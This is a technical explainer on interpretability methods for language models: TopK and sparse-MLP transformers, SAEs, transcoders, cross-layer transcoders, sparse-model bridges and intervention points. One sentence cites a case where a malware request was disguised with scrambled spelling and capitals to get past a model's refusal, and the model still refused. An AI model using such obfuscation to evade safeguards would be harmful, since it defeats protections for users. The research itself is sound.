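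TopK Language Models are meant to provide the benefits of an SAE without training one. If an SAE on an ordinary model has no unit for a concept, the analyst cannot tell whether the SAE failed to find it or the model never represented it. Two SAEs trained on the same model from different random seeds may also learn different units. Neither problem arises in a TopK Language Model, because the sparse units are the model's own hidden state.

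Takahashi and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 8, 16 or 24 layers and a stream of 1,024 or 2,048 channels. For each size, they trained a dense model and a TopK model on about 20 billion tokens of educational web text. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens. They also ran six standard tests of language understanding. The results below are for the largest size, 24 layers and 2,048 channels, with the scores expected from guessing on the multiple-choice tests.

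| Measure | Dense | TopK | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out training text | 9.33 | 11.63 | |
| Perplexity on WikiText | 11.73 | 21.98 | |
| Perplexity on LAMBADA | 22.24 | 31.91 | |
| LAMBADA accuracy (%) | 38.81 | 35.11 | |
| ARC-Easy (%) | 64.06 | 32.62 | about 25 |
| ARC-Challenge (%) | 29.52 | 21.42 | about 25 |
| HellaSwag (%) | 37.49 | 27.90 | 25 |
| OpenBookQA (%) | 25.40 | 27.80 | 25 |
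| Winogrande (%) | 53.20 | 52.33 | 50 |

Takahashi and colleagues describe the accuracies as "largely on par with the baseline" and say that at this size they differ by just a few points, but their results do not support this. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the TopK model scores about half as much as the dense one and is not far above chance. On HellaSwag it loses almost ten points and most of its lead over chance. The TopK model keeps up on OpenBookQA and Winogrande, but the dense model barely beats chance on those tests, so they can hardly show a loss. The best evidence in the TopK model's favour is LAMBADA, where the model must predict the last word of a passage. The TopK model is less than four points behind at this size, and at 1,024 channels and 24 layers it is ahead, by 33.32 to 31.61 per cent.

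On ARC-Easy, the six dense models score between 50 and 64 per cent and improve steadily with depth and width. The six TopK models score between 29 and 36 per cent, and adding layers does not reliably improve their scores.

The top-k function hurts performance about as much as halving the model's width on familiar text, and more than that on unfamiliar text. On held-out training text, the 24-layer TopK model with 2,048 channels has a perplexity of 11.63, about the same as a dense model with 24 layers and half the width (11.76). A dense model with the full width and only 8 layers does slightly better than both (11.22). On WikiText, which comes from a different source than the training text, the TopK model does much worse than the half-width dense model, with a perplexity of 21.98 against 15.99.

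Some of the loss is probably unavoidable when the top-k function acts on the stream. In the eight-channel example, applying top-2 to the stream would permanently delete the values in channels 3 and 6. A TopK Language Model with 24 layers applies top-k to the stream 22 times. Any information about the current token that a late layer needs must be in the 64 values kept each time, unless the model can retrieve it from another position through attention.

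The top-k cut makes channels easier to label. Takahashi and colleagues measured how widely each channel's activation spreads over the vocabulary, using an entropy that is lower when a channel responds to fewer tokens. In the dense model, the entropy was about 9.3 to 9.5 in the early layers and 8 to 9 near the output. In the TopK models, it was 6 to 7 in every layer with the cut and rose sharply in the last two layers, which had no cut. If the entropy uses natural logarithms, 9.4 corresponds to an even spread over about 12,000 of the 32,000 tokens, and 6.5 to an even spread over about 670.

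This comparison somewhat favours the TopK models. A channel that is zero on most tokens will have low entropy whether or not the tokens that activate it have anything in common. The formula also treats a channel's average activations as shares of a total, which makes sense only if none of them is negative, but channels of an ordinary residual stream take both signs.

One channel responds to words about work, and amplifying it steers the model towards writing about work. Takahashi and colleagues followed this channel through training checkpoints as it formed. Once formed, it carried the same concept in all layers, probably because the residual connection passes each surviving channel straight on to the next layer. This is convenient for circuit analysis because a label that an analyst finds at one layer is likely to hold at the next.

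However, knowing what the channels mean does not explain how a layer computes them. In a TopK Language Model, the queries, keys, values, MLP neurons and weights are all dense. For a given token, each of a layer's 64 active output channels may depend on all 64 active input channels, through thousands of neurons, and on the channels of earlier tokens. The paper demonstrates labeling, steering and tracing single channels, but it does not present a circuit.

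### TopK on the MLP neurons only

The Sparse Transformer leaves the stream and the attention layers as they are. Korznikov and colleagues change only the MLP, which computes

MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x)).

The output is therefore a sum of at most K columns of V_out, one for each active neuron, scaled by that neuron's activation. The model has by construction the kind of decomposition that SAEs and transcoders are trained to find in dense models. Korznikov and colleagues built the Sparse Transformer largely as a test bed where the correct decomposition is known, and they used it to compare SAEs with transcoders.

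Korznikov and colleagues trained a grid of 35 small models, each with five layers, eight attention heads and a residual stream of 256 channels. They trained each model on about 4.9 billion tokens from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories that GPT-4 wrote. The MLP had M times as many neurons as the residual stream had channels, with M set to 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64. For each width, they trained four models with K equal to 8, 16, 32 and 64, and one with no top-k limit. All 35 used the same random seed and received the data in the same order.

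The final losses fit a simple formula,

L(M, K) = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015),

which accounts for about 94 per cent of the variation across the grid. Both exponents are small. Doubling the width lowers the predicted loss by about 2.6 per cent, and halving K raises it by about 1 per cent. The ratio of the exponents gives the exchange rate between them. Going from K = 64 to K = 8 divides K by 8, and to keep the loss the same the MLP must grow by a factor of 8^0.4, or about 2.3.

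The confidence intervals for the two exponents allow the factor of 2.3 to be anywhere from about 1.9 to 3.0. The formula predicts a loss of 1.44 for the model with M = 32 and K = 8, but the measured loss was 1.466. That error is more than half the size of the predicted effect of going from K = 64 to K = 8.

The factor also describes only the step from a sparse model to a sparser one, and the step from a dense model is larger. Korznikov and colleagues matched their M = 32, K = 8 model to a dense model with similar loss and M = 4, so the sparse model needed eight times as many neurons. They are optimistic that larger models could be widened this much, because mixture-of-experts models already widen their MLPs by 8 to 64 times without a proportional increase in computation. It is an open question whether the same trade-off between width and sparsity holds for larger models and harder text, since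 the experiments used models with only five layers and children's stories, which are easy to predict.

Width also has a practical limit, because dead neurons become common in the widest models. Dead neurons still made up 15.7 per cent of the model with M = 64 and K = 16. For the rest of the study, Korznikov and colleagues therefore used the model with M = 32 and K = 8, in which 3.5 per cent were dead. It has 8,192 neurons per layer, and at most 40 of its 40,960 neurons are active on any token.

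### How interpretable the sparse neurons are

To score the neurons, Korznikov and colleagues sampled 100 from each model and had GPT-4o-mini describe the contexts in which each neuron was most active. Using only this description, GPT-4o-mini then had to distinguish ten new contexts in which the neuron was active from ten in which it was inactive. The score is the fraction it classified correctly, so random guessing gives 0.5 on average.

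| Model | Neurons per layer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrow (M = 1) | 256 | 0.565 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model (M = 4) | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model (M = 32) | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Sparse Transformer (M = 32, K = 8) | 8,192 | 0.866 |

The dense model with 8,192 neurons is the most informative comparison because it has the same width as the sparse model. Extra width alone raises the score only a little, so most of the improvement must come from the TopK function. The difference between the two models is far larger than the sampling error, with 95 per cent intervals of 0.82 to 0.91 for the sparse model and 0.61 to 0.72 for the dense one.

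Korznikov and colleagues also inspected 20 random neurons by hand, and each responded to a specific concept. One was active on planning verbs such as "brainstorm", another on the moral at the end of a story, and a third on loud noises. When they trained a dense MLP to imitate the sparse one, each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons.

These scores measure how well a short description predicts when a neuron is active. They do not measure the neuron's effect on the output, which requires interventions.

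### Circuits made only of neurons

Korznikov and colleagues extracted circuits for individual predictions. Their main example is the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", after which the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. They ranked the neurons by their effect on this probability and added them to the circuit with a beam search, which keeps several promising candidate circuits at each step.

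The circuit's faithfulness is the probability of "eat" with every neuron outside the circuit set to zero, divided by the original probability. Its completeness is the same ratio with only the circuit's neurons set to zero, so lower is better. A circuit of eleven neurons had a faithfulness of 0.95 and a completeness of 0.2.

The circuit is easy to follow. Neurons in the first layer respond to the words "for", "something" and "to". Others in the first two layers respond to a character's hunger or name. Neurons in the last three layers carry information about verbs and raise the score of "eat". Korznikov and colleagues tested the hunger neuron by setting its activation to −5 times the normal value. The probabilities of "eat", "eating" and "ate" fell sharply, while unrelated verbs such as "spin" and "wonder" became more likely.

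They repeated the extraction on 15 other examples. In 14 of them, at most 50 neurons were enough for a faithfulness of 0.95, and the median was 12.

This number is small, but it counts only part of the computation. The circuits have no attention nodes, so all 40 attention heads keep running while the search removes neurons. Only attention can move information between positions, so attention must carry the information that Jack was hungry from the third word to the last. The circuit includes the neuron that responds to hunger and the neuron that promotes "eat", but no node for the head that connects them.

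The faithfulness score also credits the circuit with attention's contribution because, unlike the measure of Arora and colleagues, it does not subtract what the model achieves with every node ablated. If attention and the token embeddings gave "eat" a probability of 0.5 with no neurons active, an empty circuit would score about 0.51. The completeness of 0.2 shows that the eleven neurons matter, since the probability falls to about 0.2 without them, but also that the other neurons and attention can still give the right answer some probability.

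The edges between these neurons are dense as well. An edge in the circuit diagram means that one neuron causally influences another, whereas an edge in the weight-sparse transformer is a single weight. The eleven neurons alone have 5,632 weights to and from the residual stream. Each circuit is also specific to one prompt, whereas Gao and colleagues look for one circuit that works for every prompt of a task.

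### Attention patterns

All three designs leave the attention pattern dense because a softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero. With 256 tokens of context, each head computes 32,896 attention weights, since each position attends to itself and every earlier position. A weight-sparse transformer with 1,024 heads therefore has about 34 million positive attention weights per full context. AbsTopK on queries and keys limits which channels contribute to a score, but every earlier position still gets a positive weight.

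The top-k function can also be applied to the attention pattern, as in the Spark Transformer (You et al.), which was built for speed. Each token attends to at most 256 tokens, and only 8 per cent of MLP neurons are active. The model uses some of its existing parameters to predict, with little computation, which entries will be active, so that it can skip the others. This reduced the number of arithmetic operations by a factor of 2.5 and made text generation up to 1.79 times as fast on a CPU and 1.40 times as fast on a GPU, at a quality competitive with dense models. A limit of 256 tokens is too loose to help an analyst much, and it would have no effect in the models of Gao and colleagues, whose context is only 256 tokens long.

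In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Draye, Lei and colleagues continued training existing models of up to 7 billion parameters with a penalty on attention connections, while constraining the loss not to get worse. The models kept their original loss with about 0.4 per cent of the attention connections. Circuits for specific tasks then had far fewer heads and MLPs and up to 100 times fewer edges between them.

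The result shows that most attention connections in an ordinary model are unnecessary for its performance, and that removing them can simplify circuits without a top-k function on the activations. The nodes in these circuits are whole heads and MLPs, so the result does not explain what happens inside each one.

Draye and colleagues also avoided the largest drawback of the three top-k designs, which all require training a new model from scratch. Takahashi and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues aim for a model that is interpretable by design. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, however, Leo Gao calls this kind of pretraining a downside of the weight-sparse approach, worth accepting only because it makes the circuits so clean.

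## Adding sparse units to a model that was trained dense

Most models that people want to explain have already been trained. Zeroing the weak activations of a finished dense model works badly, because its later layers learned to use them. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) tested this as a baseline in *Circuit Tracing*, switching off every MLP neuron below a threshold. The baseline did substantially worse on all their measures than the usual method, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a second, sparse network on its activations.

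### The two basic networks

An SAE reconstructs a vector x from a few active units. With TopK, in the notation of the 2024 SAE paper by Gao and colleagues, it computes

z = TopK(W_enc (x − b_pre))

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

and training minimises ‖x − x̂‖², the squared distance between the vector and its reconstruction. Each unit has a row of W_enc, which determines how strongly the unit activates, and a column of W_dec, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction.

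A transcoder has the same shape but a different target. It reads the input x of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output y:

z = TopK(W_in x + b_in)

ŷ = W_out z + b_out

Training minimises ‖y − ŷ‖². The result is a wide, sparse MLP that imitates the original one.

The analyst can attach these networks at several places, and the choice limits what a circuit can contain.

| Placement | What an active unit stands for | What stays hidden |
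|---|---|---|
| SAE on the residual stream | something present at this token after all earlier blocks | which block wrote it |
| SAE on the attention output | something the heads together brought to this token | which head brought it, and why it attended there |
| SAE on the MLP output | something the MLP wrote | how the MLP's neurons computed it |
| Transcoder from MLP input to MLP output | one step of the MLP's work: a pattern it detects and a vector it writes | everything attention does |

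The difference between the last two rows matters most for tracing a circuit through several layers. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, show that a transcoder unit contributes to a unit in a later layer, at the same token and directly through the stream, by

(activation of the earlier unit) × (its decoder column · the later unit's encoder row).

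The dot product depends only on weights, so it is the same for every input. Only the activation changes with the prompt.

An SAE on the MLP's output has no such fixed link, because the MLP's neurons lie between the earlier unit and the later one. Take a neuron that computes ReLU(u − 1), where u is the activation of an earlier unit. At u = 0.5, a small change in u has no effect, and at u = 3 it changes the neuron's output by the same amount. An analyst who measured the link on one prompt would therefore find either no connection or a strong one, depending on the prompt. A typical SAE unit combines many such neurons. A transcoder unit also has a threshold, but it is part of the unit itself, so the analyst can see it.

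Fixed links let an analyst guess what a unit does before looking at any text. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied the encoder row of one unit in GPT-2 small's first MLP by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggested that the unit responds to surnames, mainly Polish ones.

### Reconstruction error and error nodes

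No SAE or transcoder reproduces its target exactly. Researchers usually report the error as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), also called normalised mean squared error. FVU is the squared error divided by the squared error of always predicting the average vector, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than predicting the average.

A small reconstruction error can still make the model much worse. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's residual stream at one layer with the reconstruction from their SAE of 16 million units, the language-modelling loss rose to that of a model trained with about 10 per cent of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE scores 98.2 per cent on a more common measure, which compares the loss with the loss when the stream is set to zero. Almost any reconstruction scores well on this measure, because zeroing the stream does so much damage.

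Low reconstruction error also doesn't guarantee that the added network can replace the part it imitates. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), the transcoders' reconstruction error, measured by FVU, fell between the errors of two variants built from the model's own neurons. But replacing the MLPs with transcoders changed the model's next-token predictions substantially more than replacing them with any of the neuron variants.

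Circuit analysts usually avoid this problem by adding the error back. They run the model on a prompt, record e = y − ŷ at each layer and token, and include e in the graph as an error node. Since ŷ + e equals y, the patched model behaves exactly like the original on that prompt. The errors are specific to that prompt, so the match holds only there, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out.

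An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so any path traced back to one ends there without an explanation. Ameisen and colleagues describe a model that refused a request to write malware, which had been disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and they could not trace where the refusal came from. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a LessWrong post, notes that error nodes often carry a non-trivial share of the influence, especially on complex or rare prompts. Analysts also cannot simply remove error nodes, since doing so on the residual stream severely disrupted the model in one circuit-finding method, according to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026).

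### A test against known neurons

The Sparse Transformer's known neurons allow a direct check on whether an SAE or a transcoder finds the right units.

Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on the third of the model's five MLPs. Both had 8,192 units and k = 8, the same as the MLP. For each MLP neuron, they found the learned unit whose output vector had the highest cosine similarity to the neuron's, then averaged these similarities over all neurons.

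| | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to the true output vectors | 0.709 | 0.465 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | 0.01 | 0.038 |

The transcoder's cosine of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, and the SAE's 0.465 to about 62. If both sets of vectors were random, the score would still be roughly 0.24, because each neuron gets the best of 8,192 matches in only 256 dimensions. The SAE is therefore well above chance but far from the true neurons. The transcoder is closer but does not recover them exactly.

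The SAE receives the output vector that it must reproduce, which seems to make its job easier, but that vector alone doesn't determine which neurons produced it. The SAE could still have represented the correct answer by using the true output vectors as its decoder.

Suppose neurons 1, 2 and 3 write the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). On one input neurons 1 and 2 are active with value 1, and on another only neuron 3 is. The MLP's output is (1, 1) both times. An SAE on the output must therefore activate the same units for both inputs, so its units fail to match the active neurons in at least one case. A transcoder reads the MLP's input, which differs between the two cases, so it can activate different units for each. Korznikov and colleagues explain their result similarly, arguing that an SAE can reach a low error with units that are geometrically convenient but play no part in the computation,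 whereas a transcoder has to match the MLP's behaviour across many inputs.

One objection is that the transcoder won because it has the same form as the MLP it imitates. It also won every time when the comparison was repeated with k = 4, k = 16 and two other sparsity rules, using three random seeds each. At k = 4, for instance, it won by 0.661 to 0.378. These variants don't match the MLP's exact gating, but they are still wide, sparse layers imitating a wide, sparse layer. A dense MLP may not have a wide, sparse decomposition.

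Results on dense models are less clear. Dunefsky and colleagues compared transcoders with SAEs on GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, using ReLU with a sparsity penalty, and found that transcoders did as well or better. In a blind rating, they judged 41 of 50 transcoder units interpretable, against 38 of 50 SAE units. On Google's Gemma 2 models, though, transcoders did worse than SAEs on the MLP output, according to the same survey.

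### Transcoders that write to several layers

With a separate transcoder for each layer, the same concept may reappear at every step. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of seven units that all stood for Copenhagen, each activating the next. To shorten such chains, they used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Its units read the stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

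a^ℓ = σ(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{ℓ′ ≤ ℓ} W_dec^{ℓ′→ℓ} a^{ℓ′}

Here x^ℓ is the input to the MLP at layer ℓ, a^ℓ holds the activations of the units that read this input, and σ is a sparse activation function, JumpReLU in the original version. All layers train together. The drawback is that the number of decoder matrices grows with the square of the depth, so a model with 36 layers needs 666.

The CLT merged the Copenhagen chain into units at layer 1. On a similar prompt about capitals, the average path from the input tokens to the output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. The largest CLT for an 18-layer model had 10 million units. When it replaced all the MLPs without error nodes, the model's most likely next token matched the original model's on about half of a set of prompts that excluded easy predictions.

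Shorter paths are easier to read, but they may leave out steps that the model takes. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this for the same prompt, where the per-layer graph showed units for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other and the CLT's graph did not. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem on a toy network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), with the two XORs in the first layer and the AND in the second. With enough pressure towards sparsity, the CLT learned a lookup table from the inputs to the answer and reconstructed both layers perfectly without activating any unit in the second.

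The training objective encourages this because it penalizes a unit once for being active and adds little or no penalty for writing to further layers. In real language models there is no known algorithm to check against, so the evidence is indirect. Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes lead to sharply different explanations of the same behaviour.

### One budget for each layer, or one for all

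JumpReLU controls sparsity through a penalty whose effect is hard to predict. *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of image generators, applied the same penalty to two models. Depending on the layer, the transcoders for the image data had 137 to 584 active units per token in one model and 867 to 2,986 in the other. The second model had more because its unit activations were about ten times smaller.

TopK fixes the exact number of active units, but a CLT also needs a rule for dividing them among the layers. In *Cross-Layer TopK* (November 2026), Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues at ByteDance compared ways to do this on Qwen3-8B-Base, a language model with 36 layers. Each CLT had 32,768 units per layer. One version kept the top 10 units in every layer, or 360 per token. Another pooled the units of all layers and kept the top 360 overall, ranking each unit by its activation times the combined length of its decoder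 vectors, which puts units with long and short decoder vectors on the same scale.

| Rule | Active units per token | FVU | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 in each layer | 360 | 27.64% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Top 360 across layers | 360 | 27.07% | 0.617 | 0.902 |
| Shared across layers and a batch of tokens | 289 | 29.04% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 0.589 | 0.897 |

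The completeness and replacement scores, both from Ameisen and colleagues, measure how much of a graph's influence bypasses the error nodes. Completeness is the share of each node's incoming influence that comes from units and input tokens, averaged over nodes with more weight on those that matter more for the output. The replacement score is based on whole paths through the graph. It is the probability that a random walk backwards from the output, choosing each incoming edge in proportion to its strength, ends at an input token rather than an error node.

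The replacement score is much lower because errors accumulate along a path. If every node got 90 per cent of its input from units, a walk back through five nodes would avoid the error nodes only 59 per cent of the time.

With a fixed budget, FVU was 5 to 12 per cent in the first few layers, over 40 per cent in layers 15 to 19, and under 4 per cent in the last. The shared budget moved units to layers where the error was high, giving layer 16 about 14 units per token and layer 36 fewer than one. It improved reconstruction in 27 layers and worsened it in the last nine, from which it had taken most of the units.

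The overall gain from sharing is modest. It lowered the FVU by about half a percentage point and left more than a quarter of the variance unexplained. The rise in the replacement score from 0.577 to 0.617 is more useful for circuit analysis, but it was measured on only 100 prompts. The gap with JumpReLU is larger. JumpReLU reconstructed every layer worse despite using more active units, and it left 41 per cent of its units dead, compared with about 3 per cent.

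The version that shared its budget across a batch did slightly better than the others in training, with an FVU of 26.98 per cent. But like BatchTopK, it needs a fixed threshold for each unit after training. The researchers estimated each threshold from batches in which the unit was active. This made the thresholds too high, and the number of active units fell to 289.

Sharing a budget across layers has two side effects for circuit analysis. Layer 3 received 13.8 units per token although its error was low, probably because early units can write to every later layer. The toy CLT skipped a step for the same reason. The rule also makes a unit in layer 3 compete with units in layer 30, whose inputs the model has not yet computed when it reaches layer 3. An analyst who has recorded a full run of the original model can still apply the rule, but a replacement model running by itself, one layer at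 a time, could not.

### Making the connections sparse too

The sparsely connected transcoders mentioned earlier also limit how many other units each unit depends on. The link between two units is the dot product of a decoder column and an encoder row, multiplied by a learned mask that is either 0 or 1. Neither the dot product nor the mask changes with the input, so two units are either always or never connected. A penalty pushes most of the masks to zero.

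The first trial used Pythia-70M, a six-layer model, and combined CLTs with SAEs on the attention outputs. Reconstruction improved as the method allowed more connections. In the version the post examines most closely, a typical unit had about 100 incoming connections, and many of the units and connections made sense to a reader. A hundred connections per unit is still a lot for one person to check. Many units also died in training, which hurt reconstruction, though the same happened in ordinary SAEs and CLTs trained for comparison.

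Some of the connections may come from how SAEs divide up concepts. If the dictionary has separate units for "elephant", "lizard" and "cat" but none for "animal", a later unit that responds to animals needs a connection to each of them. Memory is another obstacle, since the number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of units.

### Bridges to a weight-sparse model

Gao and colleagues get sparse connections differently, by training a weight-sparse transformer to match the computation of an existing dense one. The sparse model then serves as the explanation of the dense one, and its connections are its few nonzero weights.

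A bridge links the dense model's residual stream to the sparse model's before each attention layer and each MLP. Its encoder f, a linear map followed by AbsTopK, maps the dense model's stream to the sparse model's, and its linear decoder g maps in the other direction. A bridge is in effect an SAE whose units are the sparse model's residual channels.

Let h_i^d and h_i^s be the dense and sparse streams at location i. Besides the ordinary loss for predicting text, training uses three terms:

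- **Translation error.** This is the sum over i of NMSE(f_i(h_i^d), h_i^s) + NMSE(g_i(h_i^s), h_i^d), where NMSE is the normalised mean squared error. It trains each bridge to predict one stream from the other.
- **Dense to sparse.** The dense model runs up to location i, the encoder converts its stream, and the sparse model finishes the computation. The loss is the KL divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, between the result and the dense model's own prediction.
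- **Sparse to dense.** The sparse model runs first, the decoder converts its stream, and the dense model finishes. The loss is again the divergence from the dense model's prediction.

The two KL terms discourage the sparse model from reaching the right answer through steps that don't correspond to the dense model's. Ideally, training would cover every mixture of sparse and dense half-layers. A four-layer model has eight half-layers, which makes 256 mixtures, so Gao and colleagues use only those that switch between sparse and dense once.

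They tested the bridges by editing a concept in the sparse model and transferring the edit to the dense one. Both models had four layers. For each task they pruned the sparse model to a circuit and chose by hand one channel that seemed important and meaningful. At every token they subtracted the channel's value on the current prompt from its value on the opposite prompt. They multiplied this difference by the channel's weights in the bridge to get a vector for the dense model, then scaled the vector by a strength between 0 (no change) and 1 (the full difference).

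In the first test, the prompt contained a string that opened with a double quotation mark. The channel, at the input to the last attention layer, distinguishes double from single quotation marks. Shifting it towards its single-quote value steeply increased the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark.

The second test used Python lines that end in "True". The next token should be a colon after "while True" and a new line after "return True". One channel at the input to the last MLP is strongly negative throughout lines that begin with "if", "while" or "except", all of which end in a colon. The prompt ended in "return True", and the edit moved the channel towards its value for "while True". The dense model's probability of a colon rose, but less steeply than in the quotation test. Gao and colleagues interpret this as a partial edit of the dense model's representation.

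The researchers made these edits after normalisation, although the bridges connect the streams before it. The unnormalised stream is not a node in their circuits. The nearest node is the channel after RMSNorm, at the input to the next block. There, the entries of both models' vectors have a typical size of about 1, whatever the scale of the streams.

The bridge's weights include a correction for the difference in scale between the sparse and dense streams. Suppose the typical entry is 2 in the sparse stream and 10 in the dense one, and the bridge has a weight of 5 between two matching channels. A change of 1 in the normalised sparse channel is a change of 2 in the sparse stream, which the bridge turns into a change of 10 in the dense stream, or 1 after normalisation. Applying the weight of 5 directly to the normalised value would make the edit five times too large. Multiplying the weight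 by 2/10 first gives the correct change of 1. Gao and colleagues rescale the bridge by the ratio of the two streams' root mean squares, averaged over a reference dataset.

The tests show that a direction found through the sparse model affects the dense model's output in the expected way, but not that the dense model computes quote type by the same steps. The evidence is also limited, since it comes from two hand-picked channels in small models, and Gao and colleagues call it preliminary. The method still requires training a weight-sparse model, which takes the extra compute described earlier. To make this practical for a large model, they suggest training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow set of important inputs, such as those involving deception or refusal.

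## Choosing intervention points in the residual stream and the MLP

To find out what one residual channel does, an analyst can overwrite it where a layer writes to it, in the stream itself, or where a later layer reads it. The results can differ a lot, even for the same channel on the same input.

### Write, stream and read

Suppose two MLPs, A and B, add 0.6 and 0.4 to a channel that starts at zero, and two later MLPs, C and D, read it. The analyst can overwrite A's contribution (0.6) before it joins the stream, the running sum (1.0) after B and before C, or the channel's value in C's own normalised copy of the stream.

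To include normalisation, let the stream have four channels, with the other three also at 1.0. The root mean square is then 1, so RMSNorm leaves every value unchanged. The table leaves out attention and anything C adds to the stream.

| Set to zero | Channel as C reads it | Channel as D reads it | Other channels, as C / D read them |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| A's write | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.13 / 1.13 |
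| B's write | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1.09 / 1.09 |
| running sum after B | 0 | 0 | 1.15 / 1.15 |
| C's read | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

Zeroing a write affects every later reader but leaves the other writer's contribution in place. Normalisation then scales up what remains, as in the earlier eight-channel example. A supplied 60 per cent of the channel's value, but removing its write lowers the reading by only 55 per cent, and removing B's lowers it by 35 per cent instead of 40. The two effects add up to 90 per cent, although removing both writes would remove the whole value.

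Zeroing a channel in the running sum removes everything written to it so far, whichever layer wrote it, so later layers can't read those contributions. If the analyst zeroed the channel between A and B, B would still add to it, but the amount might differ from 0.4 because B would compute from an altered stream.

Zeroing a channel in C's read directly changes only C's input. The channel is zeroed after the division by the root mean square, so the other channels keep their values. D may still change indirectly, because C's output changes and D reads the residual stream that contains it.

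Gao and colleagues use writes and reads as nodes, but not the running sum. In their eight-layer models, each channel has 32 nodes, 16 writes and 16 reads, so a circuit can keep A's write and C's read while dropping B's write and D's read. A single node on the running sum could not separate these writes and reads. The distinction matters in their bracket-counting circuit, where two successive attention layers write to channel 1249.

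### The same places in a dense model

In each block, tools for ordinary models usually give access to the residual stream before attention, between attention and the MLP, and after the MLP. TransformerLens, a widely used library for this work, has a name for each of these points.

| Kind of intervention | Place | Name in TransformerLens |
|---|---|---|
| Running sum | before, between and after the two halves of a block | resid_pre, resid_mid, resid_post |
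| Write | output of attention or of the MLP | attn_out, mlp_out |
| Read | normalised copy that attention or the MLP receives | ln1.hook_normalized, ln2.hook_normalized |
| Neuron | hidden units of the MLP, after the nonlinearity | mlp.hook_post |

The resid_post of one block is the resid_pre of the next. Overwriting resid_pre, resid_mid or resid_post changes everything downstream, so a large effect at resid_mid shows only that something later needs the information, not which layer wrote it or which one uses it. In a dense model, analysts also tend to overwrite the whole vector or a chosen direction, because a single channel of the stream has no obvious meaning.

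The names of intervention points are easy to mix up. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, a forum post about Google's Gemma-2-2B, uses mlp.hook_post, which holds the activations of the MLP's 9,216 hidden units for each token. In places the post calls this the MLP's output, but the output is a different vector with 2,304 entries, one for each residual channel.

Gemma 2 adds a further complication because it normalises the MLP's output again before adding it to the residual stream. The output therefore exists in two versions, before and after this normalisation, and changing a single neuron rescales the whole of the second. In the post, gradient-based estimates of the effect of changing neurons matched the measured effects when few neurons changed but were too high when many did. The post attributes the overestimates to normalisation and interactions in later layers.

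### Cutting one connection

Even when writes and reads are separate nodes, a set of nodes cannot specify which writes each read uses. If a circuit contains A's write, B's write, C's read and D's read, it contains all four routes between them. An analyst who thinks that C uses only A's contribution, and D only B's, cannot exclude the routes from A to D and from B to C.

An edge intervention can change C's input without changing D's. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (a 2026 survey) describes this kind of intervention as blocking what one sender contributes to one receiver's input. To cut the edge from A to C, the analyst removes A's contribution of 0.6 from the stream that C receives and gives D the full stream. D still reads 1.00. C reads 0.45 if the analyst recomputes its normalisation on the altered stream, and 0.40 if the analyst keeps the old divisor.

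The choice of intervention point matters most when effects cancel. Suppose C raises the score of the right answer by reading the channel, and D lowers it by the same amount. Zeroing A's write reduces both readings equally, so the score doesn't change and A looks irrelevant. With the divisor held fixed, cutting only the edge from A to C lowers the score by 0.6, and cutting only the edge from A to D raises it by 0.6.

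The circuits of weight-sparse models do not distinguish these routes either. Their edges are nonzero weights, but a write to a residual stream channel reaches later reads of that channel through addition, with no weight in between. Gao and colleagues say that pruning edges directly would be ideal, but they prune nodes because it is computationally simpler.

Node tests can also fail to distinguish two whole systems. *Partially Observed Structural Causal Models* (2026) simulates two retinas that are calibrated to respond alike but differ in how densely one layer of cells connects to the next. Clamping single cells produced similar responses in both, while changing the strength of the connections produced an average difference between them about three times as large. The simulation used only two random seeds and did not involve a language model, but the paper also proves in general that when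 the connections are hidden, node interventions are not enough to predict the effects of edge interventions.

### Path patching

The earliest version of this method for language models comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of how GPT-2 small picks the right name in sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a bottle of milk to". To measure how one attention head influences a later component, the researchers:

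1. ran the model on the original prompt and on an altered one, and stored the activations
2. ran the original prompt again with the sending head set to its value from the altered prompt and every other head frozen at its original value
3. recorded what the receiving component would have computed in that run
4. ran the original prompt a last time, changing only the receiver to that recorded value, and measured the output.

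Freezing the other heads blocks every route through them, but step 2 still recomputes the MLPs and the normalisation. The head's "direct" effect therefore includes whatever reaches the receiver through an MLP.

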